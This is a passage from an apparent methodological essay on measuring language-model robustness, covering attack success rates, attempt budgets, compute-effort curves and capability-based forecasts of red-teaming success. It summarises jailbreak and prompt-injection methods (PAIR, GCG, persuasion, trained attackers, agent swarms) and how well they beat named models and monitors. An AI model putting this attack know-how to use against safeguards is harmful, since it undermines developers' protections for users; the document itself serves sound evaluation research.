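Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. If the model under test detects the test and behaves differently, the rate measured on the control will be too optimistic.

Testers can also overcount their evidence by treating dependent attempts as separate trials. Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial because each attempt depends on those before it, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts and learns from each has run only one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. This matters for the most impressive result in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, in which a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If these were independent trials, the leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence.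 But the attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds, so there were far fewer independent trials and the bound is weaker.

κ measures how much a failure is worth when it happens, not how much the tester learns from an average trial. The attackers in the opening example show the difference. Suppose model B is the unsafe one and model A is acceptably safe, and the tester doesn't know which of them is being attacked. The last column below averages over successes and failures when it is in fact A:

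| Attacker | ASR, A and B | Evidence from one failure | Average evidence per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% and 2% | 0.015 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Middling | 35% and 55% | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Strong | 99% and 99.5% | 1.00 bit | 0.003 bits |

On average, the middling attacker provides about 40 times as much evidence per trial as the strong attacker. A failure by the strong attacker provides the most evidence of any single result, which supports the security view, but it happens in only one trial in a hundred against A, and each success is weak evidence for the wrong conclusion. This agrees with the item information calculation, where success rates near 50% were also more informative.

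### Near the floor, both views favour a stronger attacker

When attacks rarely succeed, testers should want a stronger attacker whether their concern is ranking models precisely or guarding against real adversaries. Kaur calculates how often standard benchmarks would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench, which Kaur counts as 400 prompts. A developer who halved the rate of harmful answers in this way would therefore usually see no statistically significant improvement on either benchmark.

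A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of finding the change. A test for a change in either direction needs about 4,670. Kaur chose the 1% rate as a plausible assumption for leading models, so these numbers would differ for a model with another rate.

Rates of 1% and 0.5% are about 0.7 apart in log-odds. If a stronger attacker kept that gap but raised the rates to around 59% and 41%, the formula from the previous section would give about 130 trials per model. The reduction in trials would be smaller if the attacker also narrowed the gap. Each trial might also take longer, since an adaptive campaign takes more time than sending one fixed prompt.

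### A strong attacker that still separated systems

A test by OpenAI shows that determined attackers can produce results well away from both the minimum and the maximum. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) asked 127 paid workers to make models break instructions that should take priority over a user's, such as an order to keep a password secret. The workers could revise their attacks after each failure. They competed for bounties, usually $510 for each combination of system and task type, and those who succeeded shared the money.

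The attacks targeted GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Mini-R (a version OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks), and GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor that checked its answers for violations.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The training clearly helped. The gap between 36.2% and 11.7% is about 6.6 standard errors if the tasks are independent, even though the workers made more attempts per task against the trained model. The monitor's benefit is less certain. The gap between 11.7% and 7.1% is about 1.8 standard errors, and the workers made fewer attempts when the monitor was on. The true uncertainty is probably larger for both gaps, because there were only 19 types of task and each worker attacked several combinations.

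A fixed test would have left less room to measure further progress. GPT-5-Mini-R already scored 100% on OpenAI's internal benchmark of fixed prompt injections, up from 44% for GPT-5-Mini. That benchmark used different tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the workers' results.

The workers were probably not the strongest attackers available, which may partly explain why the test worked so well as a comparison. They were remote workers with varied backgrounds and education ranging from high school to a PhD. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R, and its ASR climbed as training went on. The monitor slowed that climb considerably, even though it had done little for GPT-5-Mini-R against fixed attacks. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks might have decided that the monitor wasn't worth using.

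## The case for testing at many attack strengths

OpenAI's monitor did little against fixed attacks, but it slowed an attacker that kept improving. A single attack success rate (ASR) can miss that difference because it measures how often the attacker succeeded, not how much work it took. Supporters of a third view want testers to vary the attacker's effort and publish the full curve of ASR against effort. Testers might report the ASR after one, ten and a hundred tries, or the effort needed to reach a given ASR.

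Security engineers already rate systems by their work factor, the amount of computing an attacker must do to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. In its example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. With a budget of ten tries, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

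*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers report results at attempt budgets they have fixed in advance. Otherwise a developer could look at results across budgets and then publish the one at which its own model does best.

### Turning up the number of tries

The attempt budget is the easiest kind of effort to vary. Suppose that a single try succeeds 1% of the time against model A and 2% against model B, as with the weak attacker in the opening example, and that tries are independent. The last column of the table shows how many goals the tester needs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

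| Tries per goal | ASR, A and B | Gap in percentage points | Goals needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% and 2% | 1 | about 2,300 |
| 80 | 55% and 80% | 25 | about 50 |
| 400 | 98% and nearly 100% | 2 | about 450 |

The attacker's skill stays the same, but with more tries its success rate rises from near zero to the middle of the range and then to near 100%. The figure for 400 tries is rough, because the attacker would fail on only about eight of the 450 goals against model A and probably none against model B.

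The effort needed to reach a given ASR is a steadier way to compare the models than the gap in ASR. To reach 50%, the attacker needs about 69 tries per goal against A and 35 against B. To reach 90%, it needs about 230 against A and 114 against B. B takes about half as many tries at both levels, while the gap in ASR grows from 1 point to 25 and then shrinks to 2 as the number of tries increases.

Extra tries per goal reduce the number of goals the tester has to write, but not the total number of tries. With a limit of 80 tries per goal, an attacker that stops at its first success makes an average of 55 tries per goal against A and 40 against B. Over 51 goals, that comes to about 2,800 tries against A and 2,000 against B. Trying each of 2,300 goals once would take a similar number. Needing fewer goals still matters, because HarmBench has only 510.

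### Why the best success rate is now 80%

In the two-parameter model, a trial is most informative when the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%. If the tester varies the number of tries and records only whether any of them worked, the most informative ASR is about 80%.

Let S be the ASR after k tries, each with a small probability p of success. Then S = 1 − (1−p)^k, which is close to 1 − e^(−kp). As before, information is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of one yes-or-no result, S(1−S). On a logarithmic scale for p, where doubling p always counts as the same change, the slope is kp × e^(−kp). The information from one goal is therefore

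I = (kp)²e^(−2kp) / (S(1−S)) = (kp)² / (e^(kp) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to kp to zero gives kp = 2(1 − e^(−kp)), or kp = 2S, so the peak is at kp ≈ 1.6 and S ≈ 0.80. An attacker that succeeds on 1% of single tries should therefore get about 160 tries per goal. (Information about p itself is I/p², which peaks at the same number of tries.) The peak is broad. Information is 0.65 at the peak and 0.48 at an ASR of 50%, and any ASR between 50% and 95% provides at least 72% of the maximum.

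The peak moves because extra tries raise discrimination, which the earlier calculation held constant. The log-odds gap between A and B is 0.70 after one try, 1.18 after 80 and 4.1 after 400. At an ASR of 80%, discrimination is twice its single-try value, which more than makes up for the fall in S(1−S) from 0.25 to 0.16. As ASR approaches 100%, S(1−S) shrinks faster than squared discrimination grows.

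For a more skilful attacker, 50% is still the safer aim, because skill doesn't reliably raise discrimination.

### Recording when the first success came

Recording only whether an attack eventually succeeded doesn't show whether it took two tries or 390. Suppose the attacker gets up to 400 tries at each of 50 goals. It will probably succeed on about 49 against A and all 50 against B, a difference that reveals very little about which model is safer. But it will use an average of 98 tries per goal against A and only 50 against B.

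The tester estimates p from these records by dividing the number of successes by the number of tries. The logarithm of the estimate has a standard error of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes, or 0.14 here. B's p is twice A's, which is a gap of 0.69 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.20. The models therefore differ by more than three standard errors on the same 50 goals where they had appeared tied.

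The information from one goal works out to be almost exactly S, so it keeps rising all the way to the ceiling:

| ASR | Information from a final yes or no | Information from the first success | Share that the yes or no keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 81% |
| 95% | 0.47 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.99 | 22% |

Recording which try first succeeds requires no extra testing and recovers most of the information lost when ASRs are near the ceiling. It hardly helps near the floor, where there are few successes to record. It also gives the ASR at every smaller budget from a single run, provided the attacker would have behaved the same way with fewer tries. That condition might not hold for an attacker that knows it has 100 tries, because it might spend the first ten exploring. The error formula assumes that p stays constant from one try to the next, so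 it doesn't apply to an attacker that learns.

In a long attack run, one mistake by the judge is enough to record a false success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if all k evaluations rate the response harmful. If each evaluation independently had a 90% chance of rating the response harmful, only about 35% of attacks would count as successful with k = 10.

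The paper tested the rule on four attacks and five open-weight models. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when randomness was removed from the judge's verdicts, so the paper attributes all of it to the judge. Some tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a result by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

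The strict rule suits a tester who wants to know whether an attack works reliably. The usual rule better reflects the risk from an adversary who needs only one success. Graded severity scores would keep more detail than either rule because they would distinguish a vague answer from a complete one. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) replaces the single verdict with a probability of harm for each likely opening of the answer.

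### Measuring effort in computing power

Tries also differ in how much computation they take. One attack might send a ready-made template, while another runs the target more than a hundred times to choose its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A TFLOP is a trillion of them. Passing text through a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token (a piece of a word).

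They tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using 200 goals from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 from JailbreakBench. They allowed the attacker up to ten queries per goal and ran each test with ten random seeds. They used three kinds of attack. JailBroken picks from a fixed set of templates, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and GCG uses the target's weights.

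A risk-compute curve plots the share of goals broken against the average computing spent per goal. C@0.5 is the amount spent at the first tested budget where that share reaches 50%. These are the HarmBench results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba:

| Parameters | PAIR: ASR in ten queries | PAIR: C@0.5 in TFLOPs | GCG: ASR in ten queries | GCG: C@0.5 in TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
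| 0.5 billion | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 97% | 33.9 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 97% | 38.9 | 73% | 399.7 |

Under PAIR, the two larger models have the same attack success rate (ASR), 97%, but C@0.5 is 15% higher for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This looks like the kind of difference that ASR doesn't show when it is close to 100%.

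The 5-TFLOP gap may come entirely from the difference in model size, though, because the compute counted for an attack includes running the target. A 250-token reply takes about 1.5 TFLOPs from the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.5 from the 7-billion one. Two or three queries per goal would account for the whole gap, even if both models were equally easy to break.

The GCG results support the same conclusion. C@0.5 is 2.3 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 3-billion one, which is also the ratio of their sizes. Nearly all of GCG's compute goes to running the target, so the attacker probably needed about the same number of steps to break half of the goals on each model. The larger model may still be somewhat more robust, because GCG broke fewer goals on it in ten queries.

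Attackers pay the extra cost themselves when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware, but with a hosted model they pay the price per query and the developer pays for the computing. Testers who compare the robustness of models of different sizes should therefore also report the number of queries.

The published totals are also hard to reconcile with the compute formula, which includes the judge. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens per response, so judging one response would take about 32 TFLOPs. But C@0.5 for the template attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model is only 8.2 TFLOPs, so the totals probably leave out at least part of the judge's compute.

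Size can't distort a comparison between models with the same number of parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training, and two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Within each group, C@0.5 ranked the models in the same order as the ten-query ASR under all three attacks, although the two Qwen3 curves cross at a lower budget under PAIR. C@0.5 has so far added little to the ranking of models.

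Testing at many attack strengths is more useful for comparing attacks than testing at one. Against the third version of Tulu 3, PAIR had a higher attack success rate than the templates, 75% against 67%, but needed about twice as much computing to reach 50%. An adversary with little money might prefer the templates, so a developer who looked only at attack success rate could worry about the wrong attack.

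C@0.5 is infinite if the attacker never reaches 50% within its budget. Against the second version of Tulu 3, it is infinite for both PAIR and GCG, even though their ASRs were 42% and 31%. Two models would tie if the attacker got stuck at 49% on one and 1% on the other, so C@0.5 also has a floor problem. A lower threshold would help, as would the researchers' other summary, average efficiency, which uses the area under the whole curve. Against Tulu 3's second version, average efficiency was seven times as high for PAIR as for GCG.

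The curve also shows whether more effort would help. When the researchers developed GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on Qwen3-8B, the ASR rose quickly over the first few queries and then levelled off at about 15%, so more of these attacks would have achieved little. A different attacker might still have done much better, so varying only the number of tries does not test every kind of strength.

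### Predicting the effort from a short run

Reaching a high ASR can take thousands of tries per goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Budget@τ, the predicted number of tries needed to reach an ASR of τ. The tester estimates it from a much shorter run.

The prediction has to account for some goals being harder than others. Feng and colleagues assume that each goal has its own probability of success per try, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The tester makes n tries at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that best fit the counts.

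If every goal had the same p, the share of unbroken goals would shrink exponentially. At p = 1%, it would halve every 69 tries. Averaging (1−p)^N over a Beta distribution gives a much slower decline. For large N, the unbroken share is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so halving it means multiplying the number of tries by 2^(1/α). The researchers' fitted values of α ran from 0.15 to 1.44, which means that halving the unbroken share takes between 1.6 and 100 times as many tries. Rearranging the formula gives

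Budget@τ = n × ((1 − ASR after n tries) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

A low α means that many goals are very hard, so the budget is large. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attackers, two targets and two judges on 159 HarmBench goals. They tried each goal 10,000 times to find its true success rate, then used samples of 100 tries to predict the ASR after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each goal's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12 points, largely because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable.

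They also used samples of 200 to predict the number of tries needed to reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are accurate enough to tell a model that takes 200 tries from one that takes 500, but not to distinguish models that take similar numbers of tries.

These predictions reached only a few times beyond the data. Longer extrapolations can be much less certain, as the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. A Beta distribution that matches the figures for one and 100 attempts predicts 28% after ten attempts and a Budget@90% of about 3,800. One that matches the figures for ten and 100 attempts predicts a Budget@90% of about 10,000. Both curves go through 63% at 100 attempts, but the data up to that point don't show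 how many of the remaining goals are hard rather than impossible.

Some goals may never break. A goal with a success rate of zero looks the same after 100 tries as one with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 tries would break the second goal about 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of goals is unbreakable. If that share is above 10%, no number of tries reaches an ASR of 90%, so Budget@90% is infinite, as C@0.5 can be.

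The choice of goals matters more than the length of the run. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries at each of 1,000 goals.

Testing with one try can also be a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack generator called ADV-LLM beat random changes to the text when each had a single try, but the random changes were ahead by 15 tries. ADV-LLM had a lower α, so its success rate grew more slowly with more tries.

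### Multi-attempt results in system cards

Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, prompt injections never worked in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, they worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

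In about a fifth of the scenarios, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards, so the large budget left plenty of room to measure the safeguards' effect.

The Opus 5 card from July 2026 compares models from several developers on the prompt-injection benchmark that replaced Agent Red Teaming. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates:

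| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Fifteen attempts are enough to show a large gap between the Claude models and the others, but probably not to rank the closest pairs, such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, or GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Fifteen is also far below the most informative number of attempts for Anthropic's best models. A single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, so an attacker would need about 800 attempts against Opus 5 and 320 against Opus 4.8 to reach an 80% success rate, and more if some scenarios are much harder than others.

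Attack budgets have to grow as models improve. In a test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A better model would get the same score, even though the true success rate against Opus 5 could still be as high as 2.3% if the scenarios were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

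Anthropic has used different budgets in different tests, so its figures don't form a single curve. Comparisons between developers are even harder. The rates for OpenAI's models in the table come from Anthropic's card, and VentureBeat found that the system cards for GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no success rates by number of attempts.

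## Whether attack success can be predicted from attacker capability

A tester who wants an attack success rate (ASR) near 50%, where each trial gives the most information, has to pick an attacker before knowing how well it will do. The tester could find out with a short pilot run. A forecast would take less work, because it needs only the attacker's and target's scores on an ordinary benchmark.

The main evidence that attack success can be predicted from attacker capability comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). They tested 22 attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. They used four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers by writing prompts in ordinary language. These included PAIR, which rewrites its prompts, and PAP, which relies on persuasion and doesn't revise. The attackers tried to elicit 50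 behaviours from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each, and a separate model judged the answers.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and its February 2026 revision changed "laws" in the title to "trends", which suits the evidence better.

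### The capability-gap curve

An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) across the targets rose almost linearly with its general capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro. ASR fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted far more attacks than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse.

The capability gap, δ, is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, with both scores converted to log-odds (also called logits). The fitted line is

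logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If the attacker and target are equally capable (δ = 0), the forecast ASR is 31%. It rises to about 52% if the attacker is 0.5 ahead, and falls to 16% if the attacker is 0.5 behind and 7% if it is 1 behind. The decline is steep, but there is no sudden drop when the target overtakes the attacker.

This is the two-parameter model with benchmark scores filled in. If a target's robustness were its MMLU-Pro score in log-odds, discrimination would be 1.73, and an attack's difficulty would be the attacker's score in log-odds minus 0.46. A tester could then work out an attack's difficulty without running it.

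### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester wants to compare two targets that score 70% and 80% on MMLU-Pro, and can choose among three attackers. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It assumes independent trials on well-matched goals.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast ASR, target at 70% | Forecast ASR, target at 80% | Trials needed per target |
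|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 20% | 9% | about 160 |
| 85% | 68% | 45% | about 75 |
| 95% | 94% | 87% | about 230 |

The two targets are 0.93 apart in log-odds under every attacker, but the gap in attack success rate (ASR) is 11 points with the weakest attacker, more than 20 with the middle one and 7 with the strongest. Replacing the weakest attacker (62%) with the middle one (85%) halves the number of trials needed to tell the targets apart, but replacing the middle one with the strongest (95%) triples it.

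The best attacker for this pair would score about 83%, but any score between about 75% and 89% puts the midpoint of the two targets' ASRs between 30% and 70%, where little information is lost. A forecast near the middle of that ASR range can therefore be off by 20 percentage points and still lead the tester to a good attacker.

The forecast can't replace red-teaming. It uses only the targets' MMLU-Pro scores to tell them apart, so it always ranks the more capable target as more robust. Testers compare models to find out which ones are safer or less safe than their capability suggests, and the forecast is wrong for those models.

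### Stronger methods have steeper curves

A tester can make an attacker stronger by using a more capable model or by giving the same model a better attack method. A more capable model only moves the results along the fitted curve. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger method changes the curve, raising ASR at a given capability gap and making ASR climb faster as the gap grows.

Information per trial is a²P(1−P), where a is the slope of the curve and P is the ASR, so a steeper curve can make up for an ASR further from 50%. The next table compares two hypothetical methods. The weaker has slope 1.2 and intercept −1.5, and the stronger has slope 2 and intercept 0.

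| Capability gap, δ | Weaker method: ASR | Weaker method: information | Stronger method: ASR | Stronger method: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6% | 0.09 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 18% | 0.21 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.35 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07 |

At a gap of 1, the stronger method is more informative, even though the weaker method's ASR is much closer to 50%. The two are about equally informative at a gap of 1.1, where the stronger method succeeds 90% of the time. At larger gaps, the stronger method quickly becomes less informative than the weaker one. A tester who can choose both the attacker model and the method would do best to pair a strong method with a less capable model, which keeps the curve steep and brings the ASR back towards 50%.

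This advice assumes that ASR depends only on the capability gap, which may not be true. If it isn't, a curve fitted against the gap can be steep because the method makes good use of a capable attacker, so the slope doesn't necessarily measure how well the method separates targets.

A method's advantage can also disappear on newer models. Panfilov and colleagues found that PAP was the weakest of the four methods overall. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, it was the strongest against Fable 5.1, the newest model tested, ahead of PAIR and of TAP, another method that revises its prompts. Revising seems to have added less than one might expect, since 364 of TAP's 670 successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step.

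### How far off a forecast can be

With 50 behaviours, a single ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 36% to 64%. Fitting one line to hundreds of pairs averages out much of this noise. But if those 50 behaviours happened to be easier than most, every pair's ASR would be too high, and fitting a line wouldn't correct that.

The fit is also worse for the newest targets. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted each target separately, the capability gap explained only 29% of the variation in attack success against OpenAI's o3 and 31% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few attackers in the study can have been much more capable than these two, so many of the success rates were probably near zero, where log-odds are hard to measure. But these were also the targets most like the models a developer would want to compare today.

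The line also holds only for one attempt budget and one judge. Twenty-five attempts are few compared with recent tests, and a larger budget would raise the whole curve. Judges' mistakes can also shift it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had people check 500 answers without knowing how the automatic judges had rated them. On one small Qwen model, 79% of the answers flagged by HarmBench's judge were harmful, compared with 14% of those flagged by another judge, Granite. If a fifth of an attacker's successes were false, correcting them would lower an ASR of 50% to 40%, which on the fitted line equals a drop of about a quarter of a unit in attacker capability.

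A more serious problem is that the forecast uses general capability as a proxy for safety training. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful behaviours against Phi-4-reasoning, an open-weight Microsoft model. After the researchers gave the model extra training to resist jailbreaks, a new attacker trained against that version succeeded on none. The extra training probably did little to the model's exam scores, so a forecast based on MMLU-Pro would have given nearly the same ASR for both versions.

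### What makes a good attacker

MMLU-Pro measures academic knowledge, but an attacker mostly needs to persuade. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success across 22 attackers correlated with high scores on the test's social science sections. A model that does well on psychology questions may know more about persuasion than one that does well on chemistry questions, though the correlation can't show that this knowledge causes attacks to succeed.

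An attacker's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how often it will succeed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used eight attackers to test whether two Llama 3.1 models stayed faithful to the information they were given. The smallest attacker, Phi-3.5-mini, had the highest success rate, at 13.0% against the larger target, compared with 7.3% for Qwen2-72B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. The confidence intervals for these three attackers don't overlap. The ranking might not carry over to jailbreaks, because making a model unfaithful is a different task from making it comply with a harmful request.

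A capable attacker will also look weak if it often refuses to attack. Suppose a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 85% would succeed on 68% of goals against the target that scores 70%, but its safety training makes it refuse 40% of the goals. Its measured ASR would be 41%, the same as the line gives for a willing attacker scoring about 75%. The refusals would also cap its ASR at 60% against even the weakest target. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning attackers to remove their refusals. A tester who uses an ordinary commercial model shouldn't expect the same curve, and should at least count the attacker's refusals separately from attacks that the target resisted.

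Training can make an attacker far more successful than its general capability suggests. Fixed templates succeeded 30% of the time against Phi-4-reasoning before its extra training, while the trained attacker succeeded 97% of the time. That attacker had practised on 15 of the 100 behaviours. On the fitted line, going from 30% to 97% would take an increase of 2.5 in the capability gap, the same as replacing an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro with one that scores 92%. The fitted line has no term for specialised practice, so its predictions would probably be too low for this attacker and for OpenAI's specially trained GPT-Red.

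Very high published success rates aren't always evidence of a skilled attacker. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine targets in long conversations, and report an overall success rate of 97.14%. On the fitted line, a typical attacker-target pair would need a capability gap of about 2.5 to reach that rate. But 97.14% is 68 of the 70 harmful requests in their benchmark, so the figure probably counts a request as successful if any of the 36 pairs succeeded on it. The average pair could have done much worse, and the result can't be compared with a curve for single pairs.

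### Models of late 2026

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, offer the best check on whether the pattern still holds. Their team at Google DeepMind used four Gemini models as attackers, in order of increasing general capability, against seven targets. Each attacker ran as 16 agents that shared notes and tried to make the target call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The targets were Gemini models without their external defences, and three open-weight models. These are the ASRs over 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries to the target in each:

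| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

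Argon, the most capable attacker, is clearly the strongest, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 77%, compared with 58%, 58% and 61% for the three Flash attackers. Changing the attacker from 3.8 Flash to Argon raises the log-odds of success by nearly the same amount, about 1.65, whether the target is 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash. This is expected if attacker strength simply moves the results along a curve. The Flash attackers are too close together to rank with confidence, since each rate in the twenties has a standard error of about 4 points. Capability therefore helps to predict large differences between attackers, but not small ones.

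A target's capability is a much worse predictor of how well it will resist attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that the three open-weight models do well on standard capability benchmarks, yet even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 91% of the time against Kimi K3 and 21% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. If Kimi K3 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have to score 89% for the fitted line to explain that difference. The difference is far more likely to come from how developers trained their models to handle instructions hidden in data. A tester could sensibly use the fitted line to choose among attackers for a known target, but not to guess how well a new developer's model will resist.

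These were prompt injections with harmless goals, so they don't directly test a line fitted to jailbreak results. The harmless goals are still useful, because they give the attacker less reason to refuse and the target has to resist without recognising anything dangerous.

The tools around the attacker mattered about as much as the model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 3.8 Flash attacker succeeded 9% of the time with no collection of past strategies, and 39% of the time when it could add to a collection after each success. The same change raised Argon's success rate from 65% to 95%. An attacker's benchmark score is the same in both set-ups, so a forecast needs a separate curve for each one, as it does for each attack method.

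Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill in other areas of cybersecurity may predict skill at prompt injection. They compared five attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities in software:

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | ASR, Gemini 3.6 Flash | ASR, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.9% |
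| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.7% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 91.0% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 97.0% | 13.0% |

The order is nearly right, but with only five attackers that is weak evidence. GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench but is no better as an attacker. The figures for the 3.8 Flash attacker also differ slightly from those in the larger comparison. Its success rate against 3.6 Flash is 83% here and 89% there, and that six-point difference is as large as several of the differences between attackers.

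ExploitBench scores at least vary widely across these models. MMLU-Pro scores probably no longer do, because the multiple-choice exam suited the models of 2025 and leaves today's best little room to score higher. Kurakin and colleagues don't report MMLU-Pro scores, so the original line can't be checked against their results. Even if they did, the line's forecasts are sensitive to small score differences near the top of the exam. When the forecast ASR is around 50%, raising an attacker's score from 50% to 52% adds about 3.5 percentage points, while raising it from 94% to 96% adds about 18. A few errors in the answer key or a different way of prompting the model could change a score by two points.

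The exam also leaves little room to measure a stronger attacker. Against a target that scores 95%, the line predicts that an attacker needs to score 96.8% for an ASR of 50% and 98.5% for an ASR of 80%. If 3% of the exam's official answers were wrong, even a model that knew every subject perfectly would score only about 97%. The exam could then not distinguish an attacker well matched to such a target from one far too strong for it.

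## Whether a stronger attacker changes the order of the models

A tester who matches the attacker's strength to the models usually wants the ranking to hold against stronger attackers too. If a stronger attacker would reverse the order, more trials with the middling one would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

### When the order holds

In the two-parameter model, the more robust target always has the lower attack success rate (ASR), so a stronger attacker can't change the order. This holds even if attackers differ in discrimination, because both targets face the same attacker.

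The order can change if the targets have different slopes. Suppose the log-odds that an attack of difficulty b succeeds are 2(b − 0.3) against target C and 0.8b against target D. Making the attacker stronger then raises its success rate faster against C than against D.

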